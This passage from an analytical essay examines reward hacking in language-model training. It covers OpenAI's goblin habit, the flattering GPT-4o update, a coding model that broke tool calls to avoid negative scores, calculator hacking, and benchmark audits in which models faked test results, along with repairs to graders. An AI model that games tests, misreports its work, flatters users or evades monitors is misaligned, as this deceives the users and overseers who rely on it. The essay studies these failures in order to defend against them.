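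By then most mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so the word came up about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

The instruction to be playful explains some of that gap. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. That figure doesn't show how large the bonus was, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces 76.2 per cent is 21, and with 21 datasets a reward indifferent to these words would reach that percentage or higher about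 once in 75 tries. OpenAI also singled out this reward because it stood out from the others, which makes a chance result more likely. But chance doesn't explain well why the reward that stood out belonged to the personality in which the words were most common.

The fault was in a small segment, which is where the comparison with little-traded bets would suggest looking. But pooled pricing did not cause it, because OpenAI had made this reward specifically for that segment. The reward may not have been far wrong about any single answer, since one goblin metaphor can be charming. The problem was repetition across answers, which a reward that scores one answer at a time cannot detect.

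### Spread beyond the rewarded prompts

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training the words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. If training had doubled both rates from the levels seen in ChatGPT, a third of the extra mentions would have gone to people who had not chosen the Nerdy personality.

If a habit carries over in full, the formula for the trained policy gives an equal proportional rise, because the bonus multiplies the frequency of a rare word by the same factor on every prompt. Another reward that favoured the words everywhere would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could have distinguished the two explanations by repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, but it doesn't report doing so.

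Developers fine-tune new models on example answers, some of them written by earlier models, and this reuse probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may also have affected it directly.

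Exploits do not spread this way in betting. If a bookmaker offers generous odds on one basketball player's points, a bettor who exploits the error does not start making similar bets on football. If he did, he would lose money and stop. A policy is a single network, so training that changes how it answers one kind of prompt can change how it answers all the others.

In the experiment with simulated users who reward validation, by contrast, harmful encouragement did not spread beyond the 2 per cent who rewarded it. The difference may be that the other users rated it poorly, whereas ChatGPT's other rewards did little to penalise an occasional goblin. If so, habits that seem harmless on other prompts will spread furthest. The exploitability measure would miss this spread, because it counts only prompts on which the grader over-scores the habit.

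Learning to cheat in training can also lead to more serious faults. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on Anthropic's coding tasks. The model learnt to cheat on the tasks, and after training it would also cooperate with malicious actors.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples containing the creature words. Because it made both changes together, a decline in later models would not show how much each contributed.

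### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The first report describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of training, while the second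 describes the reward based on them as new. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

Adding a reward can reverse the overall ranking of two answers even if the existing reward stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one and the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs reward has 10 per cent of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.22 lower overall. At 40 per cent it scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favour flattery. A developer who audited only the primary reward would miss this reversal.

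Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

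*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a partly independent check, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

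The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether users liked the answers. A rating given straight after an answer also doesn't measure effects that appear over time. A user may enjoy one compliment but be irritated by a week of them, so flattery, like the goblins, could score well on individual answers and still make the chatbot worse.

Within two days, users were complaining of absurd praise. The model told one user, who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and started a full rollback on the Monday. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. Comparing behaviour before and after the rollback would therefore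 understate how much flattery OpenAI's training had produced.

This case supports the rival prediction because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, for which OpenAI had plenty of feedback, and came from a taste that many users shared. It does not test the further claim that removing a few common habits would eliminate most of the excess score, because OpenAI published no figures on how much each reward contributed.

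A common fault can do its worst harm to a small group of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average result even if flattery harmed all of them.

### A coding model trained on its users

Feedback from real users can expose faults that a fixed grader would miss. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training a coding model on the responses of people using the programming tool Cursor, with a new version as often as every five hours. They argue that users trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a bug report.

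Developers found two faults in the reward used to train a coding model. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. The model learnt to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative score. It also learnt to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The developers changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits.

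The broken tool calls are closer to informed selection than the earlier examples of training were. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0, breaking the call raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is below one half. A model that can recognise those tasks benefits from information that isn't used to compute the reward, much like a bettor who could cancel any bet that was about to lose.

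However, live feedback differs from the settlement of a bet. The argument that users will expose exploitation depends on the reward capturing what they want, and GPT-4o's users gave high ratings to answers that served them badly. Cursor also measures whether the model's edits remain in the user's code, and flattery is less likely to affect that measure than to affect a thumbs-up rating. Jackson and colleagues don't break down either fault by kind of task, so their account doesn't show whether the model exploited rare tasks more than common ones.

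### Which faults become public

OpenAI published both of its accounts after people outside the company noticed the problem. On 28 April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an instruction in OpenAI's coding tool Codex that told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction became a joke online and that OpenAI did not reply to a request for comment that night. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

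Outsiders had trouble finding the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reproduces a report from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, that GPT models had been using such words more often in its traffic. The author then asked GPT-5.5 ten times for a creature beginning with G and got "giraffe" every time. Ten open questions about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins either. The author took these results as evidence against a fault in reward training, but OpenAI's account soon contradicted that conclusion. The tests asked about creatures or fantasy, while the habit mostly appeared in metaphors about other subjects. Ten answers per test are also too few to detect an uncommon habit.

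Users are less likely to notice a fault that leaves the answer looking normal. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. It occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. At the GPT-5.4 rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would have about a 70 per cent chance of containing no example.

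The rate tripled even though OpenAI was already testing for this habit when it released GPT-5.4. The researchers had replayed old conversations with the new model and forecast only 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses. They think the forecast was too low mainly because their test environment differed from the live one. They classify the habit as reward hacking but do not identify the reward responsible. They report rates for whole models, not for separate kinds of prompt, so this case cannot show whether the habit began in a small segment, as the goblins did.

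How many faults a developer finds also depends on what its audits cover. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Mentions of goblins increased during the same months, but the audit covered behaviour such as deception, so a verbal tic would not count. The audit could also miss rare faults. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers estimated that they could reliably detect only faults that occur in at least roughly one in 35,000 responses.

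Errors in the reward system can be even harder to notice. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the written reasoning of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to its reward function. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

Published cases therefore over-represent faults that users can see. Suppose 100 faulty rewards include ten that cause obvious behaviour and 90 that do not. If developers publish accounts of five obvious faults and two hidden ones, about 71 per cent of the published cases will be obvious, compared with 10 per cent of all faults. A model's flattery in everyday conversation is easy to notice, so its prominence among published cases is only weak evidence that common errors do more damage than rare ones.

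## Audits of graders and attempts to repair them

Users can report only the faults they notice, so researchers also search graders for faults. Test suites are the easiest graders to audit because a researcher can tell an AI agent to cheat on thousands of tasks and count how often it passes.

### Exploitable tasks in five benchmarks

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Each task asks an agent to do something at a computer's command line, such as configuring a service or training a small model, and comes with its own tests. The researchers told three frontier models to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts turned up possible exploits in 395 tasks. After further attempts, automated classification and spot checks by hand, the researchers confirmed 331 tasks as exploitable and published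 3,632 successful exploits.

Two later papers by overlapping teams appear to describe the same audit, and both report 3,632 exploits, but they differ on the number of exploitable tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409.

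| Source of the count | SETA | Other four benchmarks | Total | Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 241 | 90 | 331 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 238 | 85 | 323 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 238 | 171 | 409 | 47 of 89 |

The totals of 331 and 323 are close, and the team may have dropped a few doubtful tasks. Zhong and colleagues report a rate of 16 per cent because they divide by 1,968, a total that counts 108 tasks twice. Counting each task once gives a total of 1,860 and a rate of 17 per cent.

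The increase to 409 is harder to explain. None of the increase is in SETA. Counting shared tasks twice would add fewer than 20, and a looser standard of proof can't explain all of it, since 409 is more than the 395 tasks originally suspected. The extra tasks therefore probably come from later attacks, even though the number of recorded exploits stayed the same.

Any such total is a minimum that rises as attackers improve. Zeng and colleagues later told Claude Opus 5 to cheat on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that had verified honest solutions. It succeeded on 87 per cent of them in at least one of three tries.

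In the first audit, the exploitable share ranged from 12.9 per cent in OpenThoughts-TB-dev to 24.0 per cent in Terminal-Bench-Pro. Most of the benchmarks have too few tasks for these differences to mean much, and only Terminal-Bench-Pro stands out slightly. The share was 15.7 per cent in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare frontier models, and 17.5 per cent in SETA, whose 1,376 tasks came from an automated process. The small gap suggests that attention does little to keep tests accurate. In the count of 409, Terminal-Bench 2.0 looks far worse than SETA, perhaps because researchers attacked it more.

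The same kinds of fault recur across tasks, and hundreds of test writers seem to have made similar mistakes independently. In 62 per cent of the exploits, the agent submitted work that passed the tests but did nothing useful, and in 29 per cent it made up the expected results (the categories overlap). Bercovich and colleagues stress that the exploits target each task's own tests rather than the software that runs them, which makes them harder to fix all at once.

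### Cheating on hard tasks

The audited models were following instructions to cheat, so the audit shows where cheating is possible but not where it would happen unprompted. Rates of unprompted cheating can vary widely between tasks. In an older report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run.

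METR suggests three possible reasons for the gap: o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, the tasks were harder, or the software around the model was different. None of these concerns how unusual the tasks were. METR also relied on another model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST, while on RE-Bench it read every run in three task families where high scores had already exposed cheating. This closer reading may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 43.

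Later experiments support the explanation about difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, with the same planted ways to cheat at every level. Cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on multi-step computing tasks and found that models that almost never cheated on the standard versions cheated more often on harder ones.

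Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted off-limits files in 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and found that agents opened them more often on harder tasks. They measured difficulty by how long models took, so agents on harder tasks also had more time to come across the files. But half of the agents that cheated did so for the first time in the first quarter of the run. The team also tested four models on a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass, and the models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. Roth and colleagues call this a reflex in capable coding models, so the result may be better evidence of a habit of satisfying tests than of an effect of difficulty.

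In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents built prediction models from datasets that contained shortcuts, and they cheated less when a larger dataset made the honest pattern easier to learn. The result from the task with no honest pattern seems to conflict with this, since judges recorded cheating in only 16.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent in the worst family of tasks. But the judges defined cheating narrowly. Agents often looked at the test answers in that task, which counted as cheating only if the submitted solution used them.

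All these experiments observed finished models, whereas Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested the effect of difficulty during training. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts that obeyed formatting rules, with a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". When the model had to obey every rule to score at all, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half of its outputs after 38 steps. This took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model already obeyed, and 77 when seven rules each earned partial credit, so that the model could improve gradually. Prime Intellect gives only one figure for each setting, so the small difference between 38 and 47 steps means little, but the difference between 38 and 77 is large.

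This is because training compares outputs for the same prompt. If they all fail at the honest task, or all succeed, only the bonus separates their scores. The effect can be large in the simple model of training used earlier, where each update depends on how far an output's score exceeds the average. Suppose a policy cheats in 1 per cent of attempts and cheating scores 1. If honest attempts always fail, the average score is 0.01 and a cheat exceeds it by 0.99. If 80 per cent of honest attempts succeed, the average is 0.80 and a cheat exceeds it by 0.20, so training reinforces each cheat only a fifth as strongly.

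The exploitability measure includes how often the policy produces an over-scored output, but not how well the alternatives score. The betting evidence did not suggest that the alternatives matter, because a bettor's profit from a wrong price doesn't depend on how his other bets turn out.

Prime Intellect's results do support including ease of reach. In a separate experiment with story prompts, a rewarded word that initially appeared in 7.8 per cent of outputs had spread to half of them after 11 training steps. A rarer exploit, a word that initially appeared in 0.16 per cent of outputs, spread more slowly but still reached 48 per cent after 100 steps.

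### Repeated attack and repair

Bookmakers move a price when they lose money on it. An exploited test suite doesn't lose money, so developers have to look for exploits themselves. Zhong and colleagues automated this search with three language models. One attacks the tests, another changes them to block the attack, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the new tests still accept a proper solution. The cycle then repeats on the repaired tests. This is similar to how a bookmaker opens with low stake limits and accepts small losses to learn where its price is wrong.

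The researchers tried this on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips and every task uses the same grading code. The success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62 per cent to zero. The final grading code for the task they examined combined repairs that the models had first made on 13 other tasks. But that code also rejected every honest solution, because the researchers had checked each repair against only one reference solution. They then relaxed two of the defences, after which the code accepted nearly all honest solutions and still blocked the attacks.

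Repairs worked less well on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, most of which need their own tests. Known exploits succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts after the repairs, down from 50. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39 per cent to 17, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76 per cent to 65.

Zeng and colleagues improved the method by first moving the tests to a separate workspace that the agent could not alter, then running up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with stricter checks on each repair. The table shows the results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks attempted by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one making the repairs. All figures are percentages of attempts.

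| State of the tests | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks, tests hidden | Successful attacks, tests visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate workspace | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| One repair, without checks | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
| Repeated repair, with checks | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

For the single repair, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks in advance and fixed the tests once. Repeated repair did better because blocking one exploit often led the attacking model to another that the first batch had missed. Zeng and colleagues emphasise the comparison between 72.5 and 63.1 per cent, but it is fairer to compare repeated repair with the single repair that included checks, where the gap is about 20 points. Repeated repair also cost about six times as much, so some of its advantage may come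 from a longer search.

Even then, Opus 5 could cheat on 72 per cent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, given access to the tests. A policy in training usually can't read the tests, but it gets far more than three attempts.

Thaman used simpler protections, such as restricting which files an agent could open, and cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88 per cent, without reducing honest success. Maintainers also repair tests by hand. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Most of the agents it retested then scored higher, so many of the faults had probably been penalising honest work. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight.

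Attack and repair can fix only the weak spots that an attacker finds. The studies also measured how well finished models could cheat, but did not train a policy against the repaired tests. METR gives a reason to prefer repairing the grader to punishing the policy for cheating. A policy that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### Fresh labels on the policy's outputs

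A bookmaker learns which prices were wrong when bets are settled. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrain on them. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that replacing a reward model in stages should improve true quality, but they didn't test this. Repairing test suites repeatedly worked better than repairing them once, which indirectly supports the prediction because the later repairs also responded to what the attacker was doing at the time.

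Fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs can help more than the same number of extra comparisons at the start, because training makes the outputs that exploit the grader's errors more common. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the starting model's outputs are of a kind the grader over-scores, so a random sample of a thousand would include about one. If training raises that share to 30 per cent, a thousand outputs from the current policy would include about 300.

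Sampling fresh outputs helps less when the relevant prompts are rare. In the experiment where 2 per cent of simulated users rewarded harm, a thousand fresh outputs would include only about 20 addressed to those users, however badly the policy treated them. A developer would need to deliberately sample more outputs from unusual prompts.

Fresh labels can correct a grader's weak spot once the policy has reached it, but only if the annotators can tell that something is wrong. Unlike a football result, a label is an opinion. If annotators like padding, having them compare more padded answers will reinforce the grader's error. GPT-4o's users were rating a current model, and their ratings still favoured flattery.

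### Several reward models together

A bookmaker can check its prices against its rivals' prices. Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2020) found that bookmakers do not fully use the information in rivals' odds, which may help explain why Kaunitz and colleagues could find outlying prices to bet on. A developer can make a similar check by scoring each output with several reward models and taking the average or the lowest score.

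*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises the early experiments on ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) both found that these ensembles often reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped more when their models already differed before being trained as reward models. But some errors were common to all the models in an ensemble, and these could still be exploited.

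As in Arbuzov's panel of twelve graders, averaging reduces only each grader's own, independent errors:

variance of the average error = shared variance + own variance ÷ number of graders

If both variances are 0.5, the total variance is 1 for a single grader, 0.6 for five and 0.505 for a hundred. If the errors are normally distributed, the over-estimate from choosing the highest-scoring of many equally good answers is proportional to the square root of the total variance. Using five graders therefore reduces the over-estimate by about 23 per cent, and no number of graders can reduce it by more than about 29 per cent.

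Afrin and Shihab prove that graders' scores alone can't reveal errors that all the graders share, so developers can't rely on disagreement between graders to detect them. If five graders all give a padded answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all five may be over-scoring it by 3.

Telling them apart requires an outside reference, but the reference's own errors then look like errors shared by all the graders. In the example, if the reference's errors have a variance of 0.2, an audit would estimate the variance of the shared errors at 0.7 instead of 0.5. A second reference would solve this only if its errors were independent of the first one's, which is unlikely if the two are closely related language models.

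Newer work also finds that ensembles help but can still fail. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members are unbiased, an upper bound on the loss of true quality is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so using four times as many halves the bound. It also warns that reward models built from the same base model may share errors, in which case the guarantee fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics using several evaluators. The scores were smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training they kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

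An ensemble can compensate for a weakness that only one grader has, even if no one has found it. It does little to correct a preference for long answers, because many reward models share that preference, much as football bookmakers shared the favourite-longshot bias.

### Coarser scores

A bookmaker's margin creates a threshold that the KL penalty lacks, but a developer can add one by ignoring small differences in score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give equally good answers different scores. For a prompt asking for any 2019 Wimbledon winner, one popular reward model gave one correct name −1.3 and another −19.3, while a player who had not won got −18.8.

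To estimate how uncertain a score is, the method scores each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2 per cent or so of the reward model's internal signals. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close and gives each group a whole number based on its rank. Averaging the four scores alone did not help, so the benefit came from the grouping.

With grouping, the proportion of equally good pairs that received nearly equal scores from a reward model called GRM rose from 41 to 79 per cent, but the proportion of unequal pairs in which the better answer had a clear lead fell from 97 to 83 per cent.

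The researchers then deliberately trained a reward model to favor hedging. Four-fifths of its training comparisons rewarded following instructions, and one-fifth rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the model's ordinary scores hedged more and more, and eventually followed instructions less well. Grouping the scores reduced the hedging and preserved performance on the main task.

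Viswanathan and colleagues also trained policies with four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, and tested them on three benchmarks. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and they report no significant declines. Three runs per setting make this a weak test for declines. In one setting, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent because one run failed, but the runs varied too much for the fall to count as significant.

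The mathematics results for two of the reward models show how grouping compares with a stronger KL penalty. The untrained model scored 47.2 per cent.

| Reward model | β | Ordinary scores (%) | Grouped scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 | 45.9 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 19.1 | 38.0 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Grouping mostly limited the damage from training, and three of the four grouped results still scored below the untrained model. For GRM, strengthening the KL penalty helped more than grouping. For ArmoRM, the stronger penalty alone made almost no difference, while grouping recovered most of the lost score.

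Like the margin, grouping counters small errors everywhere and does not target the areas where the grader is weak. It could remove a slight bonus for padding but not a large one for faked test results. It also ignores how far apart the groups are, so an error just big enough to move an answer into a higher group can raise its reward as much as a real improvement would.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

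Stake limits cap what a bettor can win from a wrong price, and the KL penalty similarly limits how far the policy can move from the starting model without correcting the score. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* explains why another measure of distance might work better. The talk assumes a grader whose scores agree reasonably well with true quality on the starting model's behaviour. The speaker defines reward hacking as what happens when training on those scores produces a policy with lower true quality than the starting model. The speaker's theorem guarantees a minimum gain in true quality, which is the gain in score minus a term that grows with the policy's chi-squared divergence from the starting model. A developer can raise that minimum without knowing true quality. Penalising chi-squared divergence worked better than the KL penalty in five test environments,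 including one in which a language model was trained on human preferences.

The two measures differ most for rare outputs. If an output's share rises from q to a much larger p, it adds roughly p × ln(p ÷ q) to the KL divergence but p² ÷ q to the chi-squared divergence. In the earlier example of a grader that occasionally gives enormous scores, the policy raised one output's share from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and the KL divergence rose by only about 0.013. The chi-squared divergence would rise by about 1,000, so the penalty would be hard to outweigh even with a very large score.

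But good outputs can be rare too. In the programming example, 0.1 per cent of the starting model's programs were proper solutions and 1 per cent were fakes. Raising the proper solutions to half of all programs would add about 250 to the chi-squared divergence, while raising the fakes to half would add about 25. The penalty is therefore smaller for the fakes, because the starting model produced them more often.

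These penalties normally apply with the same strength to every prompt, so they slow real improvement along with exploitation. A bookmaker can set lower limits for particular markets or customers, and a developer could similarly use a larger β on prompts where an audit has found the grader unreliable. In the citation example, that would protect users who want a message to read aloud without reducing the benefit to everyone else, though correcting the scores on those prompts would help them more.
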